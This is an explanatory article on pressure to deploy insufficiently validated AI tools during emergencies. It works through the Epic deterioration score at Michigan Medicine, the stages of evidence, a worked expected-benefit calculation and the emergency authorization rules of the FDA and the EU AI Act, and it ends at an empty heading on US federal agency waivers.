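# Pressure to deploy unready AI systems during an acute crisis

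## What is an unready AI system, and why does a crisis create pressure to use one?

An unready AI system has not met the evidence standard for its use, which is the kind and strength of proof of safety and performance that people normally require before relying on it. Gathering that proof usually takes months or years. In an acute crisis, a sudden emergency such as a pandemic, a war or a wave of cyberattacks, each day of delay does visible harm, so officials and companies may want the system before the proof exists.

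Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, faced that choice in March 2020. Even its best-case forecast had three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. Its leaders planned a field hospital for stable patients in an indoor running track and needed a way to decide whom to send there. Reuter's article *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports that, two weeks before the planned opening, they turned to a risk score from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. The score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how likely a patient is to get worse. Epic had not built it for Covid-19, and no peer-reviewed research showed how well it worked. The hospital's researchers tested it on more than 300 Covid-19 patients that spring and found a cut-off below which 90% never needed intensive care. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the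 hospital's clinical intelligence committee, said the team did not think this was enough to base decisions on. They had still considered using the score if patients far outnumbered beds, but that never happened.

### Ready for what?

Whether the Epic score was ready depends on what the hospital meant to use it for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition of validation from an international quality standard, which requires confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted a similar framework for AI models that support decisions about drugs. According to the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the assessment depends on how much weight the model's output carries relative to other evidence and how serious the result of a wrong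 decision would be.

A model can be ready for one task, such as sorting paperwork, but not for a riskier one, such as rationing hospital beds. Early in the pandemic, researchers used a computer search of patient records to confirm loss of smell as a symptom of Covid-19, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Has Helped to Guide Pandemic Response, But Requires Adequate Regulation*. A false lead would have wasted some of their time. But a false reading from a tool that allocates beds can put a patient who needs a ventilator in a bed without one.

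The same product can perform well at one task and worse at another. In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic score on two tasks using the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who got worse above a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.79 for identifying patients in danger, but only 0.65 for identifying, after 48 hours in hospital, the patients who would stay well. Singh and colleagues warned that one in ten of the patients the score marked as low-risk might still deteriorate, and that doctors should not reduce anyone's care based on the score alone.

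A system is unready when there is too little evidence that it works, and it may still turn out to be a good one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled seven studies of the same score, covering 542,983 hospital encounters, and also found 0.79. Epic's own figure of 0.80 was therefore about right, but in March 2020 no independent study existed to confirm it, and the figure would not have shown who could safely go to the running track.

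### What the accuracy figures mean

Hospitals act on a cut-off, and an AUC does not describe how a model performs at any particular one. Three other figures describe performance at a given cut-off: sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model detects; specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly clears; and positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct.

In the Michigan study, 103 of 392 hospital stays ended in intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. At the high-risk cut-off, the score flagged about 55 stays, of which roughly 41 had one of these outcomes, a positive predictive value of 74%. It missed more than 60 patients who deteriorated, so its sensitivity was only 39%. Of the 289 patients who did not deteriorate, it wrongly flagged about 14, a specificity of about 95%. A nurse therefore had good reason to act quickly on an alarm, but much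 less reason to be reassured when there was none.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, so a value from one group of patients often doesn't hold in another. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools lists values for this score ranging from 6% to 74% across studies and cut-offs. At the cut-off with the 6% value, the score had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 91%. Those figures imply that deterioration was rare, at around one case in a hundred by that study's way of counting, compared with 26 in a hundred among Michigan's Covid-19 patients. When nearly everyone is well, even a small error rate among the well produces more false alarms than true ones.

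Lowering the cut-off for flagging a patient catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, projected that AI-assisted triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 additional false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. These modelled figures depend on assumptions about prevalence and cut-offs. Most hospitals would accept that trade-off on a quiet day, but when the wards are full, each false alarm may take a bed or a nurse from another patient.

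### The evidence ladder

Developers and hospitals build up proof in stages, and each stage can expose faults that the one before it could not.

The lowest level of evidence is performance on past data. Testing this takes little time or money and shows whether a model has found any useful signal. Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies of AI triage in adult emergency patients and got an AUC of 0.874, a good result, but concluded that such figures do not establish better patient outcomes or readiness for use. Past records are also tidier than real cases. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) points out that researchers have tested language models for triage on records that nurses had already completed. Real triage is a conversation in which someone has to work out what to ask, and a model given the finished record is not tested on that work.

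External validation means testing a model on data from places or times other than those it was built on. It can reveal that a model has learned patterns specific to one hospital, or that it works less well for some patients than others. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) examined more than five million predictions for 13,737 patients. The index performed acceptably when each prediction was judged separately but poorly when judged over whole hospital encounters, and it did worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native.

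Next comes silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode. The model works on live patients in the place where it will be used, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that read ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on past data but fell to 0.50 on live patients, and at the chosen cut-off it marked every kidney as blocked. The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and had more blockages on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image file format. The training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs, so further testing on the old images would not have found the fault. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85, and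 after retraining it reached 0.91 on a second group of live patients.

Michigan could check the Epic score within weeks partly because it had already been running a silent trial. Singh and colleagues report that the hospital had been calculating the score for every inpatient since late 2018 without showing it to clinicians. Few places prepare so well, and silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published from 2015 to 2025, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians on site established to be true. As of February 2026, no formal guidelines existed for running a silent trial, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Because nobody acts on the output during a silent trial, the trial cannot show whether acting on it helps. *Clinical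 Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore holds that a successful silent trial does not by itself justify switching a system on.

A controlled trial compares people who have the tool with similar people who do not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's. Users left out symptoms or did not act on a correct suggestion. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients had predicted this failure. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

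Trials can also favour a tool. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomised 18,000 emergency patients among three triage systems. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with the Manchester Triage System, a widely used manual method. That is a very large effect for a change in how staff sort patients. The trial had a single author and took place at one hospital, so it should be repeated elsewhere before others rely on it.

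The final stage is monitored use, in which a hospital uses the system in practice and keeps measuring its performance. Only this stage can show a slow decline in performance, or that staff have stopped checking the system. Little has been published about it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to February 2026 and found 18 studies of clinical AI after development, only some of which involved live monitoring.

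### Advice, objection, override and veto

When a system has completed only some of the steps toward readiness, someone with technical knowledge will often have doubts about using it. How much those doubts can affect the decision depends on that person's standing. Advice is any expert view offered to the decision-maker. A technical objection is a reasoned statement, by someone with relevant expertise, that people should not use a system yet, or not in this way. An override is a decision to go ahead despite a technical objection. A veto is the power to stop the deployment, not just to advise against it.

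The Michigan team's view that 90% was not enough was in effect an objection to one use of the score. The objection held, but the surge that would have tested it never came. If the wards had overflowed, the hospital's leaders could have overridden the objection unless someone held a veto. An override is not always a mistake, since the objector may be wrong, or may be right about the risk when waiting would do even more harm.

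### Where the pressure comes from

Much of the pressure comes from need. KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* reported in April 2020 that dozens of hospitals were using the Epic score on Covid-19 patients while many were still struggling to validate it. Hospitals would normally have tested the score on hundreds of patients and refined it before adjusting their care, but doctors said they could not wait.

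Politicians also want visible action. A minister facing rising deaths can announce a new tool the same day, whereas a validation study offers nothing to announce for months. Some of the blame for a hard choice may also fall on the tool. Varoon Mathur, then a technology fellow at New York University's AI Now Institute, told Reuters of a worry that responsibility for tough hospital decisions was shifting to algorithms.

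Vendors have their own reasons to hurry. Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients*, a promotional article from April 2020, quoted a doctor at a customer hospital who credited the model with "helping save lives" and reported that hundreds of hospitals were using it. The Michigan study, the first public independent validation of the model in any group of patients, appeared the following year. Thin evidence is also common without a crisis. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 AI devices for reading eye images. Seven had no published evidence, and only 38% of the studies on the rest were independent of the manufacturer.

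Fear of a rival matters more in armies and AI companies than in hospitals. A general who expects the enemy to field autonomous drones first, or an executive who expects a competitor to release first, may think every week of testing gives the other side an advantage. Each side's haste then gives the other a reason to hurry, even if both would rather test.

These pressures don't make early use inevitable. Duke Health, UC San Francisco Health and Dignity Health said in Reuter's survey that they had chosen not to use risk-prediction models in their pandemic response.

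These pressures are strong because deaths from the emergency are easier to see than harm from a bad tool. Hospitals and governments count those deaths every day. Harm from the tool is spread thinly, appears late and looks much like the disease. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies machine learning in health care at UC Berkeley, asked Reuter about the patients a physician sends home, who may die and never come back. The hospital's own records would not show those deaths, so someone would have to search national mortality data or other hospitals' files to find them.

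Critics of drug regulators have long argued that regulators have the opposite bias and delay too much. An official who approves a harmful product faces hearings and named victims, while people who die waiting for a good product seldom learn that it could have saved them. The two arguments are compatible because in both, officials respond to the victims they can see. In ordinary times those are the people a bad product has injured, but an acute crisis brings news coverage of the people who are waiting. If that is right, officials who were too slow before an emergency may become too hasty during it, even if the evidence is no better.

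### How AI differs from a drug or a machine

Every copy of a model has the same faults, whereas mistakes vary from doctor to doctor. Singh and colleagues found that the Epic score fluctuated widely between its 15-minute updates, partly because it used only the latest value of each measurement and ignored earlier normal ones. Any hospital running the same model would have had the same problem.

A model's accuracy can also change while its code stays the same. Unlike a drug, whose molecule is the same in every hospital, a model depends on the data each hospital feeds it, and even on the file format. Erich Huang, Duke Health's chief officer for data quality, doubted that a model suited to the pandemic last month would still suit it next month. Early test results therefore go out of date faster for AI than for most products, and fastest when conditions are changing, as they are in a crisis.

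A hospital can switch off AI software in minutes, and sometimes repair it nearly as fast, but it cannot take back a drug that a patient has swallowed. This is a good reason to accept less evidence at the start, provided that staff can still do the work without the tool. If the hospital has cut the nursing rounds that the software's score was supposed to supplement, switching the software off leaves patients without the score or the rounds. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* calls for rollback procedures and named clinical and technical owners before each step towards live use, which a hospital can arrange even in a hurry.

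## When is it right to deploy before the usual evidence is in?

A calculation of expected benefit can show how much less evidence officials need when a tool is easy to withdraw. The expected benefit of a choice is its average result if people could face the same choice many times. For a tool that stays in use throughout a crisis, it is:

Expected benefit = weeks × (chance it works × lives saved per week − chance it fails × lives lost per week)

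or, in symbols:

E = T × [p × b − (1 − p) × c]

T is the length of the crisis in weeks, and p is the chance that the tool works. If it works, it saves b lives a week; if it doesn't, it causes c deaths a week. Both numbers are relative to what people would do without the tool, which may also be harmful. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) discusses the economist Casey Mulligan's point that people without a vaccine turn to substitutes, such as closing schools and cancelling medical appointments, that nobody has to show are safe or effective.

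### A worked example

Suppose a health ministry can introduce an AI tool that decides which patients hospitals treat first. The crisis will last 20 weeks, and the tool has a 40% chance of working. If it works, it will save 20 lives a week. Otherwise, 10 more people will die each week because staff will treat the wrong patients first.

If the ministry uses the tool from the first week to the last and never checks it, it saves 40 lives on average:

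20 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 20 × (8 − 6) = 40

The ministry could instead test the tool for four weeks and use it only if it passes. A bad tool then does no harm, and a good one has 16 weeks left in which to save lives:

16 × 0.4 × 20 = 128

Or the ministry could start using the tool at once, monitor it, and withdraw it after four weeks if it isn't working. A good tool then saves lives for all 20 weeks, and a bad one does harm for only four:

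(20 × 0.4 × 20) − (4 × 0.6 × 10) = 160 − 24 = 136

Finding out whether the tool works saves far more lives than starting early. Testing first saves 88 more lives than unchecked use. Starting at once with monitoring saves only eight more than testing first, which is the tool's average gain of two lives a week over the four weeks a test would have taken.

The ministry may fail to withdraw a bad tool, perhaps because a minister has praised it in public or because staff no longer follow the old routine. The tool would then cause 10 extra deaths a week for the remaining 16 weeks. Since the tool has a 60% chance of being bad, the expected loss if the ministry never withdrew a bad tool would be 16 × 0.6 × 10 = 96 lives. If q is the chance that a bad tool stays in use, the expected benefit of starting at once is 136 − 96q. That equals 128, the expected benefit of testing first, when q is 8/96, or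 1 in 12. If withdrawal fails more often than that, the ministry should test first.

These figures assume that the test is perfect and that monitoring gives the same answer just as quickly. Monitoring is often slower, because busy staff keep poor records. If monitoring took more than about five weeks and two days, against four weeks for the test, testing first would save more lives even if withdrawal never failed. Monitoring can also miss a bad tool, which has the same effect as failing to withdraw it, so the 1 in 12 has to cover both kinds of failure.

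### What changes the answer

Only one input changes at a time in the table. The last column gives the highest rate of failed withdrawal at which starting immediately does at least as well as testing first.

| Situation | Use throughout, unchecked | Test first | Start at once, withdraw if bad | Highest tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 128 | 136 | 8% |
| Chance of working is 10% | −140 | 32 | 4 | None |
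| Test or monitoring takes 8 weeks | 40 | 96 | 112 | 22% |
| Test or monitoring takes 1 week | 40 | 152 | 154 | 2% |
| A good tool saves 40 lives a week | 200 | 256 | 296 | 42% |

The case for starting at once is strongest when the tool could save many lives and the test would be slow. It almost disappears when a test takes a week. Preparation like Michigan Medicine's can therefore remove much of the pressure to skip testing.

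The chance that the tool works, p, matters most. Starting at once can beat testing only if the tool does more good than harm on average, which means p must be greater than c ÷ (b + c). In the example, that threshold is 10 ÷ 30, or one third. Many new products fall short of it. *Ethics of randomized trials in a public health emergency* (London, Omotade and colleagues, 2018) reports that 90% of novel medical interventions fail to prove effective for any condition. At those odds, unchecked use in the example would lose 140 lives.

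Past results are one source for this estimate. In *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks*, Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues (2020) used the success rates of earlier development programmes, which were 40% for vaccines and 23% for other drugs against infections. Statisticians call such a starting estimate a prior. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods treats a prior as information from before the study, although critics often dismiss it as a subjective belief. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) endorses the FDA's approach. A ministry would need a similar record for AI tools in comparable settings, and the developer's own confidence is a poor substitute.

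Sometimes there is no such record. Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020), in *Back to WHAT?*, distinguish risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from strict uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes, and ignorance, where they don't know all the possible outcomes. The formula fits only risk. It is still some help under strict uncertainty, because officials only need a reason to think the probability is above or below one third. Under ignorance it can mislead, because c may leave out the worst harm.

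The formula also treats all lives as interchangeable. A tool that saves 20 people in large hospitals and kills 10 in small ones counts as a success, although the 10 may never have agreed to the exchange.

### How much evidence is enough?

The same reasoning can set the evidence standard for a trial. Regulators usually limit the chance that a useless drug passes by luck, known as the significance level, to 2.5% or 5%, depending on the type of test. A stricter limit lets through fewer useless drugs, but the trial needs more patients or rejects more good drugs.

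Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the limit on the chance of approving a useless drug that would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, based on US data about harm from medical treatment. They set the harm of rejecting a good drug at the severity of the disease, on a scale where death counts as 1. They also counted the harm to patients who wait while a trial recruits, and assumed that each drug had an even chance of working.

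Pancreatic cancer had a severity of 0.71, so rejecting a good drug was about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one. The best limit on the chance of approving a useless drug was 27.9%, with 1,027 patients in each arm of the trial. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, the limit was 1.2%, with 2,414 patients per arm. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) drew on the earlier paper to argue that the FDA is far too conservative, but that paper found the usual 2.5% limit too loose for several diseases, including prostate cancer, breast cancer and diabetes.

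Under a limit of 27.9%, the share of approved drugs that are useless could be higher or lower than 27.9%, depending on how many of the drugs entering trials work. If half of them work, about 22% of the approved drugs would be useless, but if only one in ten works, about 72% would be. Drugs that reach a final trial have usually passed earlier ones, so their odds should be better than one in ten, but an AI tool that a hospital adopts in a hurry may not have passed any tests.

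Chaudhuri and colleagues extended the method to epidemics, where the harm from delay changes from week to week. In their model, approving a good drug early prevents more infections, while approving a useless one leads people to drop their precautions. They counted a death as 100 times as bad as an infection. With 0.1% of the population infected at the start and each case infecting two others, the best limit on the chance of approving a useless non-vaccine drug was 7.1%, with 242 patients per arm. When each case infected four others, the limit rose to 17.3% and the trial shrank to 158 patients per arm. For a vaccine in the slower epidemic, the limit was 13.6%, because vaccines had succeeded more often in the past.

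Starting early made a large difference. When only 0.01% of the population was infected at the start of the slower epidemic, the best limit for a drug was 1.2%, stricter than the usual 5%. Researchers could also save time without accepting weaker evidence by checking results as they came in and stopping once the answer was clear. In the slower epidemic with more people infected, this cut the average number of patients needed to approve a good drug from 242 to 148 per arm and slightly lowered the error rates.

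Some of the model's results are hard to accept. For a vaccine against a disease as deadly as MERS, a coronavirus infection that kills many patients, one scenario gave a limit of 79.2%, which would let about four in five useless vaccines pass, and a trial with seven people in each arm. The formula produces such figures partly because it ignores side effects and counts false reassurance as the only harm from a useless product. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that the threshold should depend on the product, and that faster approval suits treatments already known to be safe. Their case for faster approval would therefore not cover an AI tool that takes nurses away from sick patients.

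They also accept that regulators find it hard to withdraw an approved drug. They propose a temporary licence, similar to the FDA's Emergency Use Authorization, that would expire after one or two years unless data from the drug's use justified a normal licence. In the worked example, such a licence would reduce q, because a bad tool would go out of use without anyone having to decide to remove it.

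### Do emergencies excuse weaker research?

The philosopher Alex John London and the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argued in *Science* in April 2020 that emergencies do not justify lower standards for research. Simmons (2020) reports in *COVID-19 Treatments* that they thought many of the first Covid-19 studies had poor designs or biased reporting, and that the hundreds that followed would duplicate one another and produce positive results by chance. They called for large trials that test several treatments side by side, and asked doctors not to run small studies without control groups.

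The example supports them on the value of good evidence. Suppose the four-week test is a weak one that passes 80% of good tools and 40% of bad ones. Testing first then saves 16 × (0.8 × 8 − 0.4 × 6) = 64 lives, half as many as with a perfect test. Duplicate trials also make a false positive more likely. If 20 teams separately test the same useless drug with a 5% limit on false positives, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a positive result. At the 17.3% limit that Chaudhuri and colleagues calculated for a fast epidemic, the chance is 98%. A looser limit therefore makes sense only if officials look at all the trials together rather than acting on whichever one succeeds.

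Critics on the other side say that regulators' delays kill. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who says that the unseen victims of delay lie in an "invisible graveyard", applied the argument to the pandemic in an interview with the Niskanen Center (2022). *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* points out that faster approval could cause hundreds of extra deaths and still be right if it prevented thousands. Vinay Prasad, then the top US vaccine regulator, set out stricter rules after his team concluded that Covid-19 vaccines had contributed to at least 10 children's deaths. *The FDA kills far more people than vaccines do* objects that identifying a harm is not enough without comparing it with the benefits.

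That demand for comparison is sound, and it applies to the harm from delay as well. In the example, four weeks of testing lead to 80 more deaths if the tool works and prevent 40 if it doesn't. Given a 40% chance that it works, waiting leads to an average of 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 40 = 8 more deaths. Someone who counts all 80 after the tool has succeeded is using knowledge that officials did not have when they decided.

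The critics have a stronger case when testing is very slow. If it takes more than 15 of the 20 weeks, even unchecked use saves more lives. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the usual process of trials and approval often took several years, longer than a typical outbreak. Testing that slow would save nobody in a 20-week crisis. London and Kimmelman propose organising trials better, and experience in the pandemic gave some support to this approach. About six months into the pandemic, RECOVERY, a large British trial that compared several treatments at once, showed that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed help with breathing.

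Some ethicists and vaccine researchers wanted to save time in another way, by relaxing the protection of volunteers. In a human challenge trial, researchers give people an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the virus. These trials usually need only 10 to 50 participants and produce results much faster than large field trials. Solbakk and colleagues opposed them for Covid-19 because doctors had few treatments for volunteers who became seriously ill, and because results from healthy young adults might not apply to frail older people. They also cited an estimate that developing a reliable way to infect volunteers could take one to two years, in which case the trials would save little or no time.

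### How early use can destroy the chance to learn

In the example, starting at once is better than testing first only because monitoring reveals whether the tool works. To find that out, officials need to know what would have happened without it. If every hospital adopts the tool in the same week and deaths then fall, the cause might be the tool, better treatment or a milder form of the disease. Comparing hospitals before and after adoption doesn't solve this, because conditions change quickly in a crisis. A triage tool's correct alarms can also look false, because the nurse responded and the patient recovered.

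The Ebola outbreak of 2014–2015, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, shows how misleading results can be without a fair comparison. London and colleagues describe how foreign patients who flew home for treatment survived more often than patients who stayed in West Africa. Some of those who flew home had received experimental drugs, and rumours spread of highly effective "secret serums". But they had also received the best supportive care available. The rumours added to public resistance to the randomised trials that could have separated the effect of the drugs from that of the care.

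Doctors may also resist trials. In March 2020, Angus observed in *Optimizing the Trade-off Between Learning and Doing in a Pandemic* that a doctor who thinks a drug will probably help feels compelled to give it, because the patient is in front of them and the benefit of a trial seems remote. Thousands of patients then receive treatment outside any trial, and nobody learns from the results. Angus suggested trials that compare several treatments at once, so that fewer patients go untreated, and that quickly drop treatments that do badly.

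Early use can also close off research by convincing people that the question is settled. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* (Barosa, Jamrozik and Prasad, 2023) argues that in an emergency officials may present experts as agreeing when they don't, and then call further trials unethical because they would deny people something that works. The usual ethical test is clinical equipoise, which permits random assignment as long as informed experts disagree or are unsure which option is better. Equipoise can persist even when most doctors favour one option. In the paper's example, observational studies had suggested that drugs to prevent blood clots helped critically ill Covid-19 patients, but randomised trials later found that the drugs increased bleeding and probably did net harm.

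A ministry can use a tool early and still keep a comparison group by introducing it in stages. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the tool, but in a random order, so the ministry can compare hospitals that have it with those still waiting. A new system can rarely go everywhere on the first day, so randomizing the order may add little delay.

In the worked example, suppose that half the hospitals, chosen at random, use the tool for the first four weeks. The average gain over those weeks falls from eight lives to four, so the total is 132 instead of 136. If the ministry gives the tool to every hospital and learns nothing, the total is 40 lives, the same as with unchecked use. Giving it to every hospital is therefore better only if the ministry has more than a 23 in 24 chance of getting the right answer without a comparison group and acting on it.

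Barosa and colleagues accept that officials may have to act on weak evidence at the start of an emergency. They propose that any such policy should include a plan for collecting better evidence and fixed dates for reviewing the policy. In the example, before the first hospital switched the tool on, the ministry would schedule the four-week review and state which results would lead it to switch the tool off.

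## What do emergency rules allow officials to skip?

None of the main emergency rules for civilian products requires officials to set both a review date and the results that would end a product's use. The rules let an official's judgement replace part of the normal proof, and they differ in how much proof they still require. Four of them can apply to AI. The FDA can issue an Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for a medical product, including software that counts as a medical device. The European Union's AI Act lets national authorities permit a high-risk system before its assessment is complete. US federal agencies can waive some of the White House's requirements for their own use of AI. The UK's regulator can grant an exceptional use authorization for a medical device that lacks the usual safety mark.

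| | US EUA | EU AI Act, Article 46 | US federal agency waiver | UK exceptional use authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares an emergency? | The health secretary | Nobody, but the applicant must show exceptional reasons | Nobody | Nobody, but the manufacturer must show an immediate clinical need |
| What evidence remains? | Enough to believe the product may be effective and its benefits outweigh its risks | Enough for the authority to conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements | A written risk assessment, plus any practice the agency has not waived | Clinical and technical evidence, judged case by case |
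| Who signs? | The FDA commissioner | The national market surveillance authority | The agency's chief AI officer | A senior official at the regulator |
| Who learns of it? | The public, with reasons, and the clinicians and patients concerned | The European Commission and other member states | The public, with a justification | The public, through a list of devices and dates |
| When does it end? | When the health secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the EUA | After a limited period, while the assessment continues | When the chief AI officer revokes it | On a set date, unless the regulator extends it |

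### Emergency Use Authorization in the United States

Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, is the legal basis for the EUA. Officials must first find that an emergency exists or could arise involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, a disease that such an agent may cause, or an attack on US forces. A pandemic meets this requirement, but a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals would not, no matter how many patients it put at risk. After the finding, the secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) declares that emergency authorizations are justified, and the FDA commissioner can then issue them for individual products.

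Officials have interpreted the military ground for emergency authorization broadly. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) allowed emergency authorization of painkillers for troops wounded by firearms and explosives.

Before issuing an EUA, the FDA must conclude that the product meets four criteria:

1. The agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition.
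2. It is reasonable to believe, on all the scientific evidence available, that the product may be effective in diagnosing, treating or preventing it.
3. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

The second criterion, that a product "may be effective", departs furthest from normal practice. A new type of device ordinarily needs "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", a phrase FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* uses about an Ebola test that went through full review. Drugs usually need "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, a standard that Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021), in their article on Covid-19 authorizations, contrast with the emergency wording. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), "may be effective" requires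 a lower level of evidence. That evidence can come from foreign trials, animal experiments or laboratory work, and the statute calls for well-controlled clinical trials only "if available".

The gap is narrower for some devices than these phrases suggest. In ordinary times, many devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and showing this may not require a new clinical trial.

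Neither standard sets a numerical threshold. A triage tool with a 10% chance of success "may" be effective, but in the worked example, using it unchecked would cause more deaths than it prevented. The third criterion should exclude such a tool, but it can do so only if officials estimate the potential benefits realistically. In a crisis, they must make that estimate before anyone has measured the benefits.

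An EUA can also relax rules unrelated to effectiveness. The FDA may waive good manufacturing practice and prescription requirements. Use under an EUA does not count as a clinical investigation, so doctors can give the product to patients without following the FDA's rules for research. A separate HHS declaration can protect manufacturers and clinicians from lawsuits, except those over willful misconduct. Congress also left decisions under section 564 to "agency discretion", which generally keeps courts from reviewing them.

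Officials must still ensure that people are informed about the product, as far as the emergency makes this practicable. Clinicians and patients must be told that the FDA has authorized it only for emergency use, what its significant risks are, and how much about those risks is unknown. Patients must also be told that they can refuse it. This right is harder to exercise with software that scores every patient in the background than with a drug or a nasal swab, because patients can't refuse a score they don't know about.

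When the FDA authorizes an unapproved product in an emergency, it must set conditions for reporting adverse events, but it can choose whether to require data on how well the product works. For a triage tool, the performance data matter more, because staff seldom report a death that looks like the ordinary course of the disease, and only a deliberate comparison of outcomes would reveal the harm.

Much of the review can happen before a crisis. The FDA accepts data from developers in advance and can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA) for a potential emergency. It also encourages developers to design controlled trials that could run during an emergency, alongside an EUA or instead of one.

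### High-risk systems and live facial recognition in the EU

The AI Act classes some uses of AI, such as sorting emergency patients, as high-risk and sets requirements for them, including data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets these requirements. Article 46 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 46*) lets a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, permit a specific system before the assessment is complete. The authority can do this for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. These grounds are much wider than those in section 564 and could cover an attack on a power grid.

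Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority permit the use of a high-risk AI system before its conformity assessment is finished. The permission covers one country and lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. The authority may grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. But it has to reach that conclusion without the full assessment that would normally support it, so how well this safeguard works depends on what its staff can check in a few days.

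In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission, provided that they request it during or after the use without undue delay. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results, though this cannot undo an evacuation or an arrest that relied on them.

The EU AI Act leaves emergency exceptions for AI in medical devices to the law that already governs those devices. Article 59 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation lets national authorities permit a device in the interest of public health before it has been assessed under that regulation.

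Article 5 of the Act bans police from using live biometric identification, such as facial recognition on street cameras, in public places. It makes exceptions for a few purposes, including finding abduction victims and preventing an imminent terrorist attack, but only where national law allows them. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but the grounds for approval stay the same. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data. They can also delay registering the system in an EU database, but they must still assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

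The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 46 and the biometric exceptions in Article 5 unchanged. It added two bans to Article 5, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Its larger effect was to delay the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

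Until those dates, Article 46 waives little, because a developer can sell a high-risk system without completing the Act's assessment even without a crisis. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A public hospital that bought a triage tool during an emergency in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before the Act's requirements applied, unless the developer significantly changed its design.

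Governments can also avoid the Act altogether, since it does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion, examined in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024), has no time limit and requires no application.

### Waivers for US federal agencies

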